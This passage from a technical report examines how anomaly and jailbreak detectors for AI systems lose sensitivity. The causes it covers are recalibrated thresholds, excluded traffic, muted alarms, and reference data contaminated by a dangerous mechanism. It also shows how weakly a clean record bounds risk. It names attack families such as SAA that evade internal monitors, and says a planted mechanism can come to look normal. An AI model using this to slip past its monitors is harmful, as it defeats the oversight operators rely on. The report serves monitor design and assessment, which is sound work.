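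With a calibration set as small as 200 prompts, chance could explain a false-alarm rate of only about 9%, and most of the measured rates were higher. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on an equally small sample from ToxicChat, it raised fewer false alarms than with Dolly, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number. Some of the reference data for MTK and the probe also came from Dolly. Dolly prompts therefore scored unusually low, which made the thresholds too low for prompts from other sources.

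The researchers then did what a careful operator would do, and set new thresholds on real ToxicChat prompts. False-positive rates came back close to 5%. Average detection across the twelve attack families changed as follows:

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 95% → 71% | 88% → 68% | 77% → 51% | 77% → 40% |
| GradSafe | 78% → 70% | 86% → 65% | 75% → 35% | 74% → 41% |
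| HiddenDetect | 62% → 49% | 13% → 9% | 4% → 9% | 77% → 53% |
| Perplexity baseline | 34% → 25% | 29% → 23% | 36% → 21% | 23% → 12% |

MTK's average detection was between 55% and 74% after recalibration. On Mistral, HiddenDetect improved because its curated threshold had been too strict for real traffic, where it produced only 2.6% false alarms. Recalibration lowered that threshold and raised average detection from 3.7% to 9.4%, which is still very poor.

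The higher detection rates in the table came with more false alarms than the thresholds were set to allow. The probe on Llama-2 caught 95% of attacks with a threshold nominally set for 5% false alarms, but that threshold produced 20% on real users. Recalibrating to an actual false-positive rate of 5% left the probe itself unchanged but lowered detection to 71%. An operator who had approved the system because of the 95% figure, then recalibrated after complaints, would have a detector that missed 29% of attacks instead of 5%.

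Even a 5% false-alarm rate is far too high for a busy service, because a million harmless prompts a day would produce 50,000 false alarms. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best average detection rate for any internal detector was 42%, for the probe on Llama-3. MTK had the highest AUROC on that model, 0.96, but its detection rate was 17%. None of these tests used a false-alarm rate as low as the 0.1% in the worked example.

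The averages also hide large differences between attack families. At the 5% setting, MTK on Llama-3 caught 96% of AutoDAN attacks but only 0.2% of SAA attacks. On Mistral, it caught 11% of AutoDAN attacks and 100% of SAA attacks. In 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a model, the detector caught fewer than 20% of attacks in at least one sizeable family, despite an AUROC of 0.85 or more. Changing the reference examples can also raise detection for one family while lowering it for another.

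These gaps are worse than bell curves would predict. MTK's AUROC for SAA on Llama-3 was 0.918. If the scores for attacks and normal traffic followed bell curves of equal width, that AUROC would give a sensitivity of 55% at MTK's measured false-positive rate, but the measured sensitivity was 0.2%. Attacks within a family can be so similar that their scores bunch together, and a small change in the threshold can then decide whether the detector catches nearly all of them or nearly none. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11% of SAA attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. An operator who raised the threshold to cut the false-positive rate by those roughly two percentage points would miss 89% of these attacks. The smooth decline from 46% to 28% in the worked example may therefore be a poor guide to how detection of any particular danger would change.

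The study makes the detectors look better than they would in practice because it used public attacks that had not been tuned against them. An adversary who knew about a detector could tune attacks to evade it. However, sensitivity here means recognising an attack prompt, whether or not the model then did anything harmful. When the researchers checked 40 responses that an automated grader had marked as harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm, so a missed prompt is often less serious than it appears from the percentages. The four models are also small and old by current standards.

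### Losing detection and keeping the false alarms

Raising the threshold can reduce detection and still fail to prevent false alarms. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested guardrails for AI agents based on text similarity. Its calibration rule set thresholds so high that none of 192 harmless replies from either of two models, Luna and Sol, raised an alarm. The researchers then changed the wording of the harmless requests and the format of the source documents. With the same thresholds, 8% of Luna's harmless replies and 36% of Sol's raised alarms. On Luna, the stricter threshold had also cut the number of real positives detected from 11 out of 19 to 1.

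These numbers are small, and the researchers changed the wording and the formats together, so they cannot say which was responsible. An earlier round of the same study is perhaps more worrying for anyone who relies on a clean record. Its test requests followed the same templates as the calibration requests, and the stricter threshold produced no false alarms but missed all 13 real positives.

Activation monitors for AI agents can drift in the same way. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a threshold meant to flag 10% of harmless cases flagged 14 of 75 (18.67%) in the test data. If the calibration and test data had come from the same source, the probability of that many false alarms would have been less than 0.2%.

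The same study shows how many examples recalibration requires. An operator who sets the threshold at the highest score in a calibration set of harmless examples needs at least 59 independent examples to be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 5%, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. One of the study's test settings had only 23, too few even for a target of 10%. By the same arithmetic, a target of 0.1% requires 2,995 examples. After a shift in traffic, all of the examples must come from the new conditions.

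Someone also has to establish that the new examples are harmless. Suppose an operator skips this step and recalibrates on 10,000 recent cases, of which 20 are dangerous and have the highest scores. At a target of 0.1%, the standard rule puts the threshold at the tenth-highest score. Only nine of the 20 would then raise an alarm, even though the detector ranked all 20 above the harmless cases. The more common dangerous cases had become before the operator recalibrated, the higher the threshold would go.

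### When a stricter threshold costs almost nothing

Raising the threshold lowers sensitivity only slightly if dangerous cases score far above it. In the worked example, the mean dangerous score is close to the threshold, so each increase of 0.1 in the threshold lowers sensitivity by about four percentage points. If the mean were 6 instead of 3, sensitivity would be 99.8% at the original threshold, 99.2% at 3.59 and 97.2% at 4.09.

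Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, found such a case with adversarial images. Their method runs 100 clean reference images and a batch of 50 incoming ones through a classifier, then compares the internal features the classifier computes for each group. One of its two measures compares how widely the features spread. The other adds small random noise to the images and compares how the features respond.

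The researchers used CIFAR-10.1 as a benign shift. It is a set of ordinary photographs that differs somewhat from CIFAR-10, on which they had trained the classifier. Under the original thresholds, the noise measure raised false alarms on 7.8% of the shifted batches and the spread measure on 9.8%, while both caught every batch of adversarial images. The researchers then raised the thresholds until only 1% of the shifted batches caused false alarms. Detection of adversarial batches fell by less than half a percentage point, to 99.57% for the noise measure and 99.93% for the spread measure.

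Zhou and colleagues infer that the original thresholds were too sensitive to small, acceptable differences, and that the detector already had enough information about attacks. This is convincing for their experiment, but the benign shift was mild, and pooling 50 images makes a pattern much easier to see than in a single image.

Performance fell quickly when the researchers mixed adversarial images with clean ones. With both measures combined and batches of 50 images, the method detected 65% of batches when 10% of the images were adversarial, 15% when 5% were, and 5% when 2% were. The last detection rate is about the same as the false-positive rate. Larger batches helped at the higher shares, but even with 1,000 images the method detected only 11% of batches in which 2% were adversarial. According to their analysis, halving the share of adversarial images requires about four times as much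 data for the same performance. The method could therefore detect an attack that floods a service with altered inputs, but would probably miss a dangerous mechanism that runs in one conversation out of many thousands.

The two bodies of evidence are consistent if the amount of detection lost by raising the threshold depends on the distance between the threshold and the dangerous scores. That distance was large in Zhou and colleagues' work and very small for the jailbreak detectors, at least for some families.

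### More alarms than reviewers can read

There is a good case for raising the threshold even when it lowers sensitivity, because an alarm helps only if someone reads it. Suppose the operator leaves the threshold at 3.09 after the shift, and the ten reviewers choose 1,000 of the 4,800 daily alarms at random. The detector still flags 46% of dangerous cases, but the reviewers read only 21% of the alarms, so they see about 10% of dangerous cases. With the threshold at 3.59, they read every alarm and see 28% of dangerous cases. That is almost three times as many, because the reviewers spend their time on the cases most likely to be dangerous.

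Reviewers could get the same benefit without raising the threshold by sorting each day's 4,800 alarms by score and reading the top 1,000. A threshold of 3.59 would flag those same 1,000 cases, so reviewers would see the same 28% of dangerous cases either way. With the lower threshold, though, the log would contain 3,800 unread alarms a day, and anyone who read it could see that the organisation was short of reviewers. Once the operator raises the threshold, those 3,800 cases are no longer logged as alarms, and it appears from the log that reviewers have dealt with everything suspicious.

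An operator can thus make the right choice and still end up with a clean record that is weaker evidence of safety than it was before the traffic shifted. If 20 dangerous cases pass through, reviewers can expect to see nine under the original conditions and between five and six after the threshold rises. Six months without a confirmed anomaly would be even weaker evidence if the reviewers had instead sampled at random from the backlog.

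Another argument for fewer alarms is that people may stop noticing the real ones. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested this in network security. Volunteers, recruited mainly through university mailing lists and computer security courses, decided which of 50 simulated alarms about suspicious logins to pass on to a senior analyst. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The study calls this share the "false alarm rate", which is different from the false-positive rate. Nobody told the volunteers how reliable the system was or whether their answers were right.

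The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer. A median of 33% of the alarms it passed on were real, compared with 80% in the other group. Most of this difference comes from the mix of alarms rather than worse judgement, since the group with more false alarms received only seven real alarms and 43 false ones. If it had judged each kind of alarm as well as the other group did, about 40% of the alarms it passed on would have been real, and the measured mean was 42%. Both groups gave the correct answer about three-quarters of the time.

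The most important result for a clean record is the share of real alarms that the volunteers recognised. The mean was 78% in the first group and 69% in the second, while the medians were 83% and 86%, and the difference was not statistically significant. With 51 people in the analysis and only seven real alarms in the second group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also lasted less than an hour, which left little time for anyone to grow tired of the alarms. The study cites earlier work by Sawyer and Hancock on phishing emails, in which people became worse at spotting attacks only when 99% of the messages were harmless.

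An anomaly detector on a busy AI system would normally be in that range. If 20 of a million cases a day are dangerous, more than 99% of the alarms in the worked example are false at either threshold. Raising the threshold from 3.09 to 3.59 improves the chance that an alarm is real from about one in 500 to one in 180, but it also reduces the share of dangerous cases flagged from 46% to 28%. With enough staff to read all 4,800 alarms at the lower threshold, the operator would do better to raise it only if the extra alarms made reviewers so inattentive that the share of real alarms they recognised was less than about 60% of the share they would recognise at the higher threshold. In the login experiment, the ratio of the two means was 88%. On this evidence, a shortage of reviewers is a stronger reason to raise the threshold than their loss of attention, though nobody has shown that the result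 holds for people who have dismissed alarms for months.

### Fixing the miss rate instead

Operators could also decide how many dangerous cases they are willing to miss and accept however many alarms result. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, built a system that takes this approach to detecting unusual images. They count normal images as positive, so the "false positives" in their title are what this report calls misses. They cite benchmark results in which thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images missed 60% to 96% of unusual ones.

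The system first sends every input to a human expert. As the experts identify unusual inputs, it estimates the share of them that each possible threshold would have missed and adds a margin for statistical error. It then adopts the threshold that needs the fewest reviews while keeping that total at or below 5%. Experts also label a random sample of the inputs that pass, one in five in the experiments, because the unusual inputs among them would otherwise never be found.

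In this design, the right threshold depends only on the scores of unusual inputs, so a change in harmless traffic doesn't affect it. If harmless scores rise, the system sends more harmless cases to the experts. Usually, the operator instead keeps the reviewers' workload steady and lets the miss rate change. The weighted rule for the Gemini probes falls between these two approaches because it penalizes both misses and false alarms.

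In the worked example, a miss rate of 5% requires a threshold of about 1.36. The detector would then raise about 88,000 false alarms a day before the new customers arrive and 196,000 afterwards. At five minutes per alarm, checking them would take nearly 900 reviewers before the change and nearly 2,000 after it. No operator could afford to guarantee a 5% miss rate with this detector. The operator could afford the original setting of 1,000 alarms a day because it had accepted, perhaps without calculating it, that the detector would miss 54% of dangerous cases.

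The system also needs to see enough unusual examples before it can let any input pass without review. In simulations where a fifth of the inputs were unusual, Vishwakarma and colleagues had to review the first 1,770 inputs on average. When 2.5% were unusual, they had to review about 14,200. In both cases, that means roughly 350 unusual examples. If 20 of a million cases a day are dangerous, experts would have to read everything for more than two weeks to find that many. For a danger that nobody has yet seen, they would have to keep reading indefinitely. The method is therefore much better suited to catching unfamiliar brain scans in hospitals, one of its intended uses, than to finding a rare hidden mechanism in a language model.

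If the unusual inputs change, the system can exceed its limit for a while. The designers' most cautious remedy is for the system to start again as soon as it detects the change, sending every input to the experts until it finds a safe threshold for the new conditions. An overloaded operator who raises the threshold after a shift sends the experts fewer inputs instead.

*ASAT*, a follow-up by Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), let the system improve its scoring method as well as its threshold, using the unusual inputs that experts had found. With one common starting score, this raised the share of normal images that could pass without review by more than 40% by the end of the run, while misses stayed below 5%. But the score had specialised in the unusual images seen so far, so when a different kind appeared, the miss rate at first rose further above the limit than in the older system,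 though it soon came down again. The mathematical guarantee covers only unchanging conditions and applies to a more cautious version of the method than the one in the experiments.

Both systems assume that the experts label every case correctly. Yamada and colleagues consider this reasonable for specialists, but in the login experiment volunteers overlooked between a fifth and a third of the real alarms on average. Random mistakes would mostly slow the system down. Mistakes would do more damage if reviewers tended to miss the dangerous cases that look ordinary, because the detector also scores those as normal. The system would then underestimate its miss rate and relax its threshold.

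## What narrowing the detector's scope does to detection

Operators can also reduce alarms without changing the threshold, by limiting which cases, signals or verdicts can trigger an alarm. Someone comparing two months of the record would then see the same threshold in both and could easily conclude that the detector was as sensitive as before.

### Excluding a category of traffic

The bluntest way to reduce false alarms is to stop monitoring the traffic that causes most of them. Suppose they come mainly from long agent sessions, in which the AI system runs code and operates other software by itself. If the operator routes these sessions around the detector, the AI system still handles them, but the detector can no longer flag any that are dangerous.

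A sufficiently strange case will still raise an alarm after the operator raises the threshold. In an excluded category, sensitivity is zero however extreme the case. Overall sensitivity is the sum over all categories

S = Σ wᵢ kᵢ sᵢ,

where wᵢ is the share of all dangerous cases that fall in category i, kᵢ is 1 if the detector covers that category and 0 if it does not, and sᵢ is the sensitivity within it. The category's share of ordinary traffic does not appear in the formula, so excluding 5% of traffic can remove far more than 5% of the dangerous cases.

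In the worked example, suppose agent sessions make up 5% of the million harmless cases a day and have an average score of 1.5, while the rest still average 0. With the threshold at 3.09, agent sessions produce about 2,800 false alarms a day and all other traffic about 950. Suppose also that eight of the 20 dangerous cases occur in agent sessions, because the system has more freedom there and meets more situations unlike its training. Excluding agent sessions reduces false alarms to a number ten reviewers can handle, but it also puts 40% of the dangerous cases outside the detector's scope.

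The effect on overall sensitivity depends on how those eight cases score. The table assumes that dangerous cases elsewhere still average 3.

| Setting | False alarms per day | Sensitivity if dangerous agent sessions average 3 | Sensitivity if they average 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3,750 | 46% | 65% |
| Threshold of 3.63 for all traffic | 960 | 26% | 48% |
| Threshold of 4.59 for agent sessions only | 1,000 | 30% | 46% |
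| Agent sessions excluded | 950 | 28% | 28% |

If dangerous agent sessions have an average score of 3, excluding agent sessions reduces detection about as much as raising the threshold does. If their average is 4.5, they stand out from harmless agent sessions as clearly as dangerous cases do elsewhere, and exclusion is much worse. Compared with a separate threshold for agent sessions, it avoids only 50 alarms a day, or about four hours of review, and lowers sensitivity by 18 percentage points.

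Reviewers might still welcome the exclusion of agent sessions. Even in the more favourable case, only about one in 380 alarms from these sessions is real, compared with one in 170 from other traffic. Reviewing those alarms therefore looks like a poor use of time, even though an agent session is about 13 times as likely to be dangerous as a case from other traffic.

The 40% figure is an assumption, and the operator cannot check it without confirmed dangerous cases. The mix of attacks can greatly change overall sensitivity. At the detection rates Tehabsim and colleagues measured for the MTK detector on Llama-3, overall sensitivity would be 48% if AutoDAN and SAA attacks were equally common, but almost zero if every attack were SAA.

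### Muting repeats and counting only severe alarms

A mute rule is less drastic. After a reviewer dismisses an alarm, the software might hide further alarms for 30 days if they have the same signature, such as the same customer using the same tool. The detector still scores every case, and the first alarm of each kind still reaches a reviewer. But the operator misses dangerous cases that share a signature with something harmless. For example, an agent that reads a password file to steal the password may have the same signature as one that reads it to install software.

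Suppose harmless alarms with a given signature occur at random, λ times a day on average, and each one that a reviewer sees mutes that signature for d days. The mute is active for a share λd/(1 + λd) of the time. For a signature that harmless traffic produces once a week, a 30-day mute is active 81% of the time. It hides 81% of the false alarms with that signature and, if dangerous cases arrive independently of harmless ones, 81% of the real alarms too. Unlike a higher threshold, which would remove the lowest-scoring alarms first, the mute removes alarms regardless of score. For a signature that harmless traffic produces once a year, the mute is active only 8% of the time, so the rule hides the largest share of real alarms when their signature is common in harmless traffic.

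Muting does little harm to detection if one mechanism causes many alarms and the reviewer recognises the first as real. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses it, nobody reviews the later ones. If reviewers recognise 70% of real alarms, roughly the average in the login experiment, five independent readings would give a 99.8% chance that at least one reviewer noticed the danger, compared with 70% for a single reading. The real benefit would be smaller, because a detail that misleads one reviewer may mislead the others.

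Operators can also grade alarms by severity and count only the highest grade. The detector raises the same alarms as before, but the record omits those with lower grades, including dangers that look minor at first, such as an agent making a small unauthorised change to its own permissions. Even an extreme anomaly score does not keep such an event in the record, because the grade reflects apparent harm, not strangeness. If graders give the top grade to a quarter of the real alarms in the worked example, sensitivity falls from 46% to 12%.

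### The Uber test vehicle

Several such restrictions acted together in a fatal self-driving car crash. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the system did from the system's own data.

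The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. Uber trained its human operators to watch for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, but had not designed the system to expect them. The system classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. It identified an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact.

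At that point, the software suppressed emergency braking for one second. Uber told investigators it had added this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The delay was time for the system to check the hazard and for the operator to take over, but the system did not alert her when it began. After the delay, the system was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision, and it could no longer do so within its braking limits. Instead, 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at about 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian.

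Volvo's own emergency braking was also off, but to avoid conflicts with Uber's system rather than because of false alarms. Both companies expected Volvo's radar to interfere with Uber's, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

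The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, so it would be wrong to blame the crash mainly on the one-second delay. The investigators accepted that a brief suppression may be technically reasonable, but concluded that it reduced safety, particularly because the system also would not brake hard just to soften an impact. Uber later removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash.

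This is a case of alarm suppression, but the NTSB did not find that Uber had taken a lack of alarms as evidence that the car was safe.

### Dropping a signal or requiring two to agree

Many monitors combine several signals, and operators may switch off the one that causes the most false alarms. The other signals still cover all the traffic, but the monitor will miss any danger that only the disabled signal would have detected. The loss may be small if the signals largely duplicate one another, but it can be severe if the disabled signal was poor on average yet unusually good at detecting one kind of danger.

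The perplexity baseline that Tehabsim and colleagues tested is a signal of this kind. On Llama-3, at a false-positive rate of about 5%, it caught an average of only 23% of attacks, and its average AUROC was 0.595, not much better than chance. But it caught every SAA attack, which adds a specially crafted string to a harmful request, while none of the four internal detectors caught even 1% of them. When the researchers removed that string from 850 such prompts, MTK's detection rate on Llama-3 rose from 0.7% to 97%. The string keeps MTK from detecting the request, but it is so improbable as text that the perplexity baseline flags it easily. An operator who judged the signals by their averages would probably discard the only one that reliably caught SAA attacks.

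Another option is to raise an alarm only when two detectors agree. Both still check all the traffic, but the operator misses every case that only one of them flags. For any kind of danger, the pair can be no more sensitive than the weaker detector. For example, a rule that required both MTK and the perplexity baseline to flag a prompt would catch at most 0.2% of SAA attacks on Llama-3.

Even so, requiring agreement can improve detection if the operator also lowers the thresholds. Suppose the operator in the worked example adds a second, equally good signal with independent errors. If both thresholds stay at 3.09, the pair raises about one false alarm a day, but sensitivity falls from 46% to 22%. If the operator lowers both to 1.86, the pair raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, as the single signal did, and sensitivity rises to 76%. An operator who adds the second signal only to reduce alarms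 would have no reason to lower the thresholds, and so would miss this gain. The example's assumption of independent errors is also optimistic, since an unfamiliar customer's requests may look strange to both detectors.

Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast detector with a low threshold to select suspicious inputs, then checking those with their functional attribution method. This would save much computation, because functional attribution took about 12 seconds per input on a model with two billion parameters, while the faster methods took about 0.1 seconds. But it works only if the first stage selects the dangerous inputs. On the backdoor that responds to biographies of software engineers, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.55. If its scores followed bell curves and it passed on 10% of harmless inputs, it would pass on about 14% of the dangerous ones, so the two stages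 together would miss at least 86% of them, however accurate the second stage was.

### Adding the new traffic to the reference data

After new customers arrive, an operator can add their conversations to the reference data and rebuild the detector. The rebuilt detector still scores every case, but it treats the new traffic as normal and so raises fewer alarms about it. This is sensible if the new traffic is harmless, but if a dangerous mechanism is already active there, the detector treats that mechanism's activity as normal too.

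The Mahalanobis distance shows how this happens. Suppose the mechanism moves a model's activations d standard deviations from the average in one direction, which originally adds d² to the squared distance. If a share p of the new reference data contains the mechanism, those examples pull the average towards themselves and widen the spread. The mechanism then adds only

(1 − p)²d² / (1 + p(1 − p)d²).

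For a mechanism eight standard deviations from the average, the contribution falls from 64 to 38 if p is 1%, and to 14 if p is 5%. The contribution can never exceed (1 − p)/p. When p is 5%, that limit is 19, so even a far more extreme mechanism would add little more.

A dangerous mechanism has much less effect on this detector when it is rare among the reference examples. If only 20 in a million contain it, its contribution stays at almost 64. The risk is greater when the mechanism runs in a large share of a new category. Other detectors can be more fragile. For example, one that measures the distance to the nearest reference example might accept the mechanism after a single close match.

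Nkashama, Félicien and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, measured this effect in network security. They trained detectors on normal network traffic mixed with attacks, which made up as much as 12% of the training data, and kept the proportion of attacks in the test data constant. The table gives average sensitivity over 20 runs for six of the detectors on KDDCUP, a dataset about 20 years old, and the more recent CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

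| Detector | KDDCUP, clean training data | KDDCUP, 12% attacks | IDS2018, clean training data | IDS2018, 12% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGMM | 96.7% | 39.3% | 41.3% | 20.6% |
| Plain autoencoder | 99.4% | 71.4% | 59.5% | 26.6% |
| NeuTraLAD | 99.9% | 89.4% | 55.7% | 25.8% |
| DSEBM | 99.4% | 99.1% | 37.0% | 35.7% |
| DAE-LR | 99.9% | 98.9% | 57.6% | 41.6% |
| DUAD-LR | 99.3% | 97.6% | 73.8% | 46.9% |

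An autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct normal data, so a poor reconstruction suggests an anomaly. If its training data includes attacks, it may learn to reconstruct them too. DAE-LR, an improved version, also encourages normal examples to cluster inside the network. DUAD-LR adds a step that repeatedly sorts the training data into groups and keeps the more uniform groups, which can remove some of the attacks.

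These defences worked well on KDDCUP, where most attacks look quite different from normal traffic, but much less well on the newer dataset, where many look like it. Nkashama and colleagues say this similarity is why DUAD-LR struggled to remove the attacks. An operator who tries to clean new AI traffic before retraining has the same problem, because the dangerous cases that look most ordinary are the hardest to remove.

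The researchers chose each threshold using labelled attacks, which an operator with a clean record would not have. False alarms also sometimes made up a larger share of all alarms. On KDDCUP, the share of DAGMM's alarms that were real fell from 91% to 43%. Retraining on contaminated data therefore does not necessarily reduce the number of alarms, unless the operator also raises the threshold.

Results from other fields are mixed. *Serial-OE* (2025), a study of anomalous sound detectors, found that every method it tested performed worse as the normal training data contained more anomalies. It also estimated that a similar amount of anomalous data could improve performance by nearly 5% if researchers identified it correctly and used it in training. *SIGL* (2020), which detects malware in software installations, was more robust. Its AUROC usually stayed above 0.90 even when malware made up 25%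 of its training data and the same malware appeared in the test.

Keenan and colleagues tested contamination on an image classifier with a planted backdoor. When 5% of the trusted images contained the backdoor's trigger, the AUROC of one version of functional attribution fell from 0.997 to 0.878, but it did not change when the same share contained a different trigger. In this test, contamination weakened detection only of the mechanism present in the trusted images.

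Keenan and colleagues call the decline graceful, which is fair for the AUROC. Sensitivity at a false-positive rate of 0.1% could fall much more steeply. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, it would be 79% with clean trusted images, 54% with 1% contamination and 7% with 5%.

Some detectors also use known attacks as reference examples, and changing these examples can have surprising effects. MTK compares each prompt with 800 harmless and 800 malicious examples. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 600 malicious examples from one collection with prompts that resembled SAA attacks but did not appear in the test. They refitted the detector and reset its threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. Each figure is an average over three sets of reference examples.

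| Model | SAA attacks detected | Average detection of the other 11 families |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% → 70.6% | 61.0% → 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% → 100% | 78.5% → 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% → 100% | 56.3% → 49.2% |
| Mistral | 43.8% → 32.4% | 47.2% → 9.5% |

On Llama-3, the change led to complete detection of a family that MTK had almost entirely missed, with a small loss in detection elsewhere. On Mistral, the same change made detection worse for SAA and far worse for the other families. As a control, the researchers replaced the 200 examples with additional malicious prompts from the original collection. On Mistral, average detection of the other families then fell only to 41.7%, so most of the drop came from the SAA-like prompts.

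Even an unplanned change in the reference examples can affect detection. When Tehabsim and colleagues held the test prompts fixed on Mistral and drew new reference examples at random, detection of SAA attacks ranged from 0% to 100%. They reset the threshold for the same false-positive rate each time, so an operator who tracked only false alarms would have seen little sign of the change.

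## How much a quiet record changes the probability of danger

Raising the threshold and narrowing the detector's scope both make a dangerous system more likely to produce a clean record. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much less reassuring this makes the record.

Imagine 1,000 deployed systems, 100 of which contain a dangerous mechanism. Before anyone looks at the records, a system picked at random has a 10% probability of being dangerous. This is the prior probability, p. Reviewers have nothing to confirm on the 900 safe systems, so all 900 have clean records. Some of the dangerous systems have clean records too, because the mechanism never ran or the detector missed it. Let q be the probability that a dangerous system stays silent in this way. If q is 20%, then 20 of the 920 systems with clean records are dangerous, or about 2.2%.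 In general, the probability of danger after a clean record is

pq / (pq + 1 − p).

If q is 0, a clean record proves that the system is safe. If q is 1, the formula returns p, so the record leaves the probability of danger unchanged. The number of alarms and the length of the record affect the result only through q. An operator who raises the threshold gets fewer alarms and moves q towards 1.

A clean record multiplies the odds of danger by q, whatever those odds were, so people who disagree about the prior can still agree on how strong the record is as evidence.

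### Independent and shared misses

Suppose the mechanism acted five times during the six months. In the worked example, the detector's sensitivity was 46.4% at the original threshold, 27.8% after the operator compensated for a small shift in harmless scores, and 13.8% after a larger one. If misses are independent, a detector with sensitivity s misses all five actions with probability (1 − s)⁵. If the detector catches either all five or none, that probability is 1 − s. The table uses these sensitivities and a prior of 10%.

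| Sensitivity | q, independent misses | Probability of danger | q, shared misses | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 4.4% | 0.5% | 54% | 5.6% |
| 28% | 20% | 2.1% | 72% | 7.4% |
| 14% | 48% | 5.0% | 86% | 8.7% |
| 0% (traffic excluded) | 100% | 10% | 100% | 10% |

If the misses are independent, a quiet record from the original detector lowers the probability of danger to a twentieth of its prior value, while one from the detector with the highest threshold only halves it. Both detectors raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, so their records look the same. If the misses are shared, a quiet record from even the original detector leaves the probability above half its prior value.

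Assessors of safety-critical software have long argued about whether to assume that tests are independent. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), they usually justify independence by pointing out that demands on the software are rare and that the software and its surroundings effectively reset between demands. A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), holds that some doubt about independence is warranted in many situations.

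The main reason for doubt remains after a reset. The same mechanism probably produces similar internal activity each time it runs, so an anomaly detector gives it similar scores. If the first score falls below the threshold, the next four probably will too. The jailbreak results fit this pattern. The MTK detector caught nearly all the attacks in some families and almost none in others, so it would often catch or miss five attacks from the same family together.

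*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a similar effect in programs that separate teams write for the same task. Even if the teams work independently, their programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. One program's failure is a sign that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too. In the same way, a miss is a sign that the mechanism is hard for this detector to catch.

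Whether misses are shared also determines how much an operator gains by waiting. At a sensitivity of 14%, 20 independent occasions without a confirmed alarm would reduce the probability of danger to 0.6%, so a longer record could make up for a weak detector. If the misses are shared, the probability stays at 8.7% whether the record covers 20 occasions or 2,000.

Most detectors probably fall between the two columns. An assessor who can't tell where may prefer a cautious estimate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a way to make one for software that has not failed. The assessor states only a range for the failure rate that faulty software might have, then calculates with the lowest rate in the range, because faulty software with that rate is the most likely to pass testing. The equivalent for an anomaly record is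 to use the lowest sensitivity that the assessor considers plausible.

### The rule of three

A clean record can also be used to estimate an upper limit on how often dangerous cases occur. Suppose reviewers examine N cases thoroughly and find none dangerous. If dangerous cases occur at a rate r, the chance of finding none is (1 − r)ᴺ, which is close to e^(−rN) when r is small. This chance falls to 5% when rN is about 3, so the reviewers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If reviewers find no danger in 3,000 cases, the rate is probably below one in 1,000.

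A detector with sensitivity s reveals only a share s of the dangerous cases, so the limit becomes 3/(N × s). Multiplying this by N limits the expected number of dangerous cases during the whole record to 3/s. A clean record is therefore compatible with up to six or seven dangerous cases at a sensitivity of 46%, 11 at 28%, and 22 at 14%. More traffic lowers the limit on the rate of danger but not the limit on the number of dangerous cases, which is the same for a system that handled a thousand cases as for one that handled a billion.

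The limit is valid only if dangerous cases occur independently and at a constant rate, and the detector is equally likely to catch each one. The operator must also know the detector's sensitivity, or at least a lower bound on it, and reviewers must recognise every real alarm. If they recognise only 70%, as the volunteers in the login experiment roughly did, the effective sensitivity falls from 46% to 32%, and the limit, which was between six and seven cases, rises to nine.

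If misses are shared, a clean record may set no upper limit on the rate of danger. Suppose there is an 86% chance that a detector misses every action of a mechanism. The record will then be clean at least 86% of the time, however often the mechanism acts. No rate makes a clean record as unlikely as 5%, so the operator can't exclude any rate with 95% confidence. In this extreme case, setting a limit requires a sensitivity of at least 95%.

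### Surveys for freedom from disease

Veterinary authorities have the same problem when a country wants to show that its animals are free from an infection. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, give the basic formula. If n animals are tested, the probability of detecting the infection at least once is

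1 − (1 − P × Se)ⁿ,

where Se is the sensitivity of the test and P is the design prevalence, the share of animals that would carry the infection if it were present. Authorities have to choose P before they can calculate anything. For a design prevalence of 1%, a perfect test needs about 300 negative animals to reach 95% confidence, and a test with a sensitivity of 46% needs about 650.

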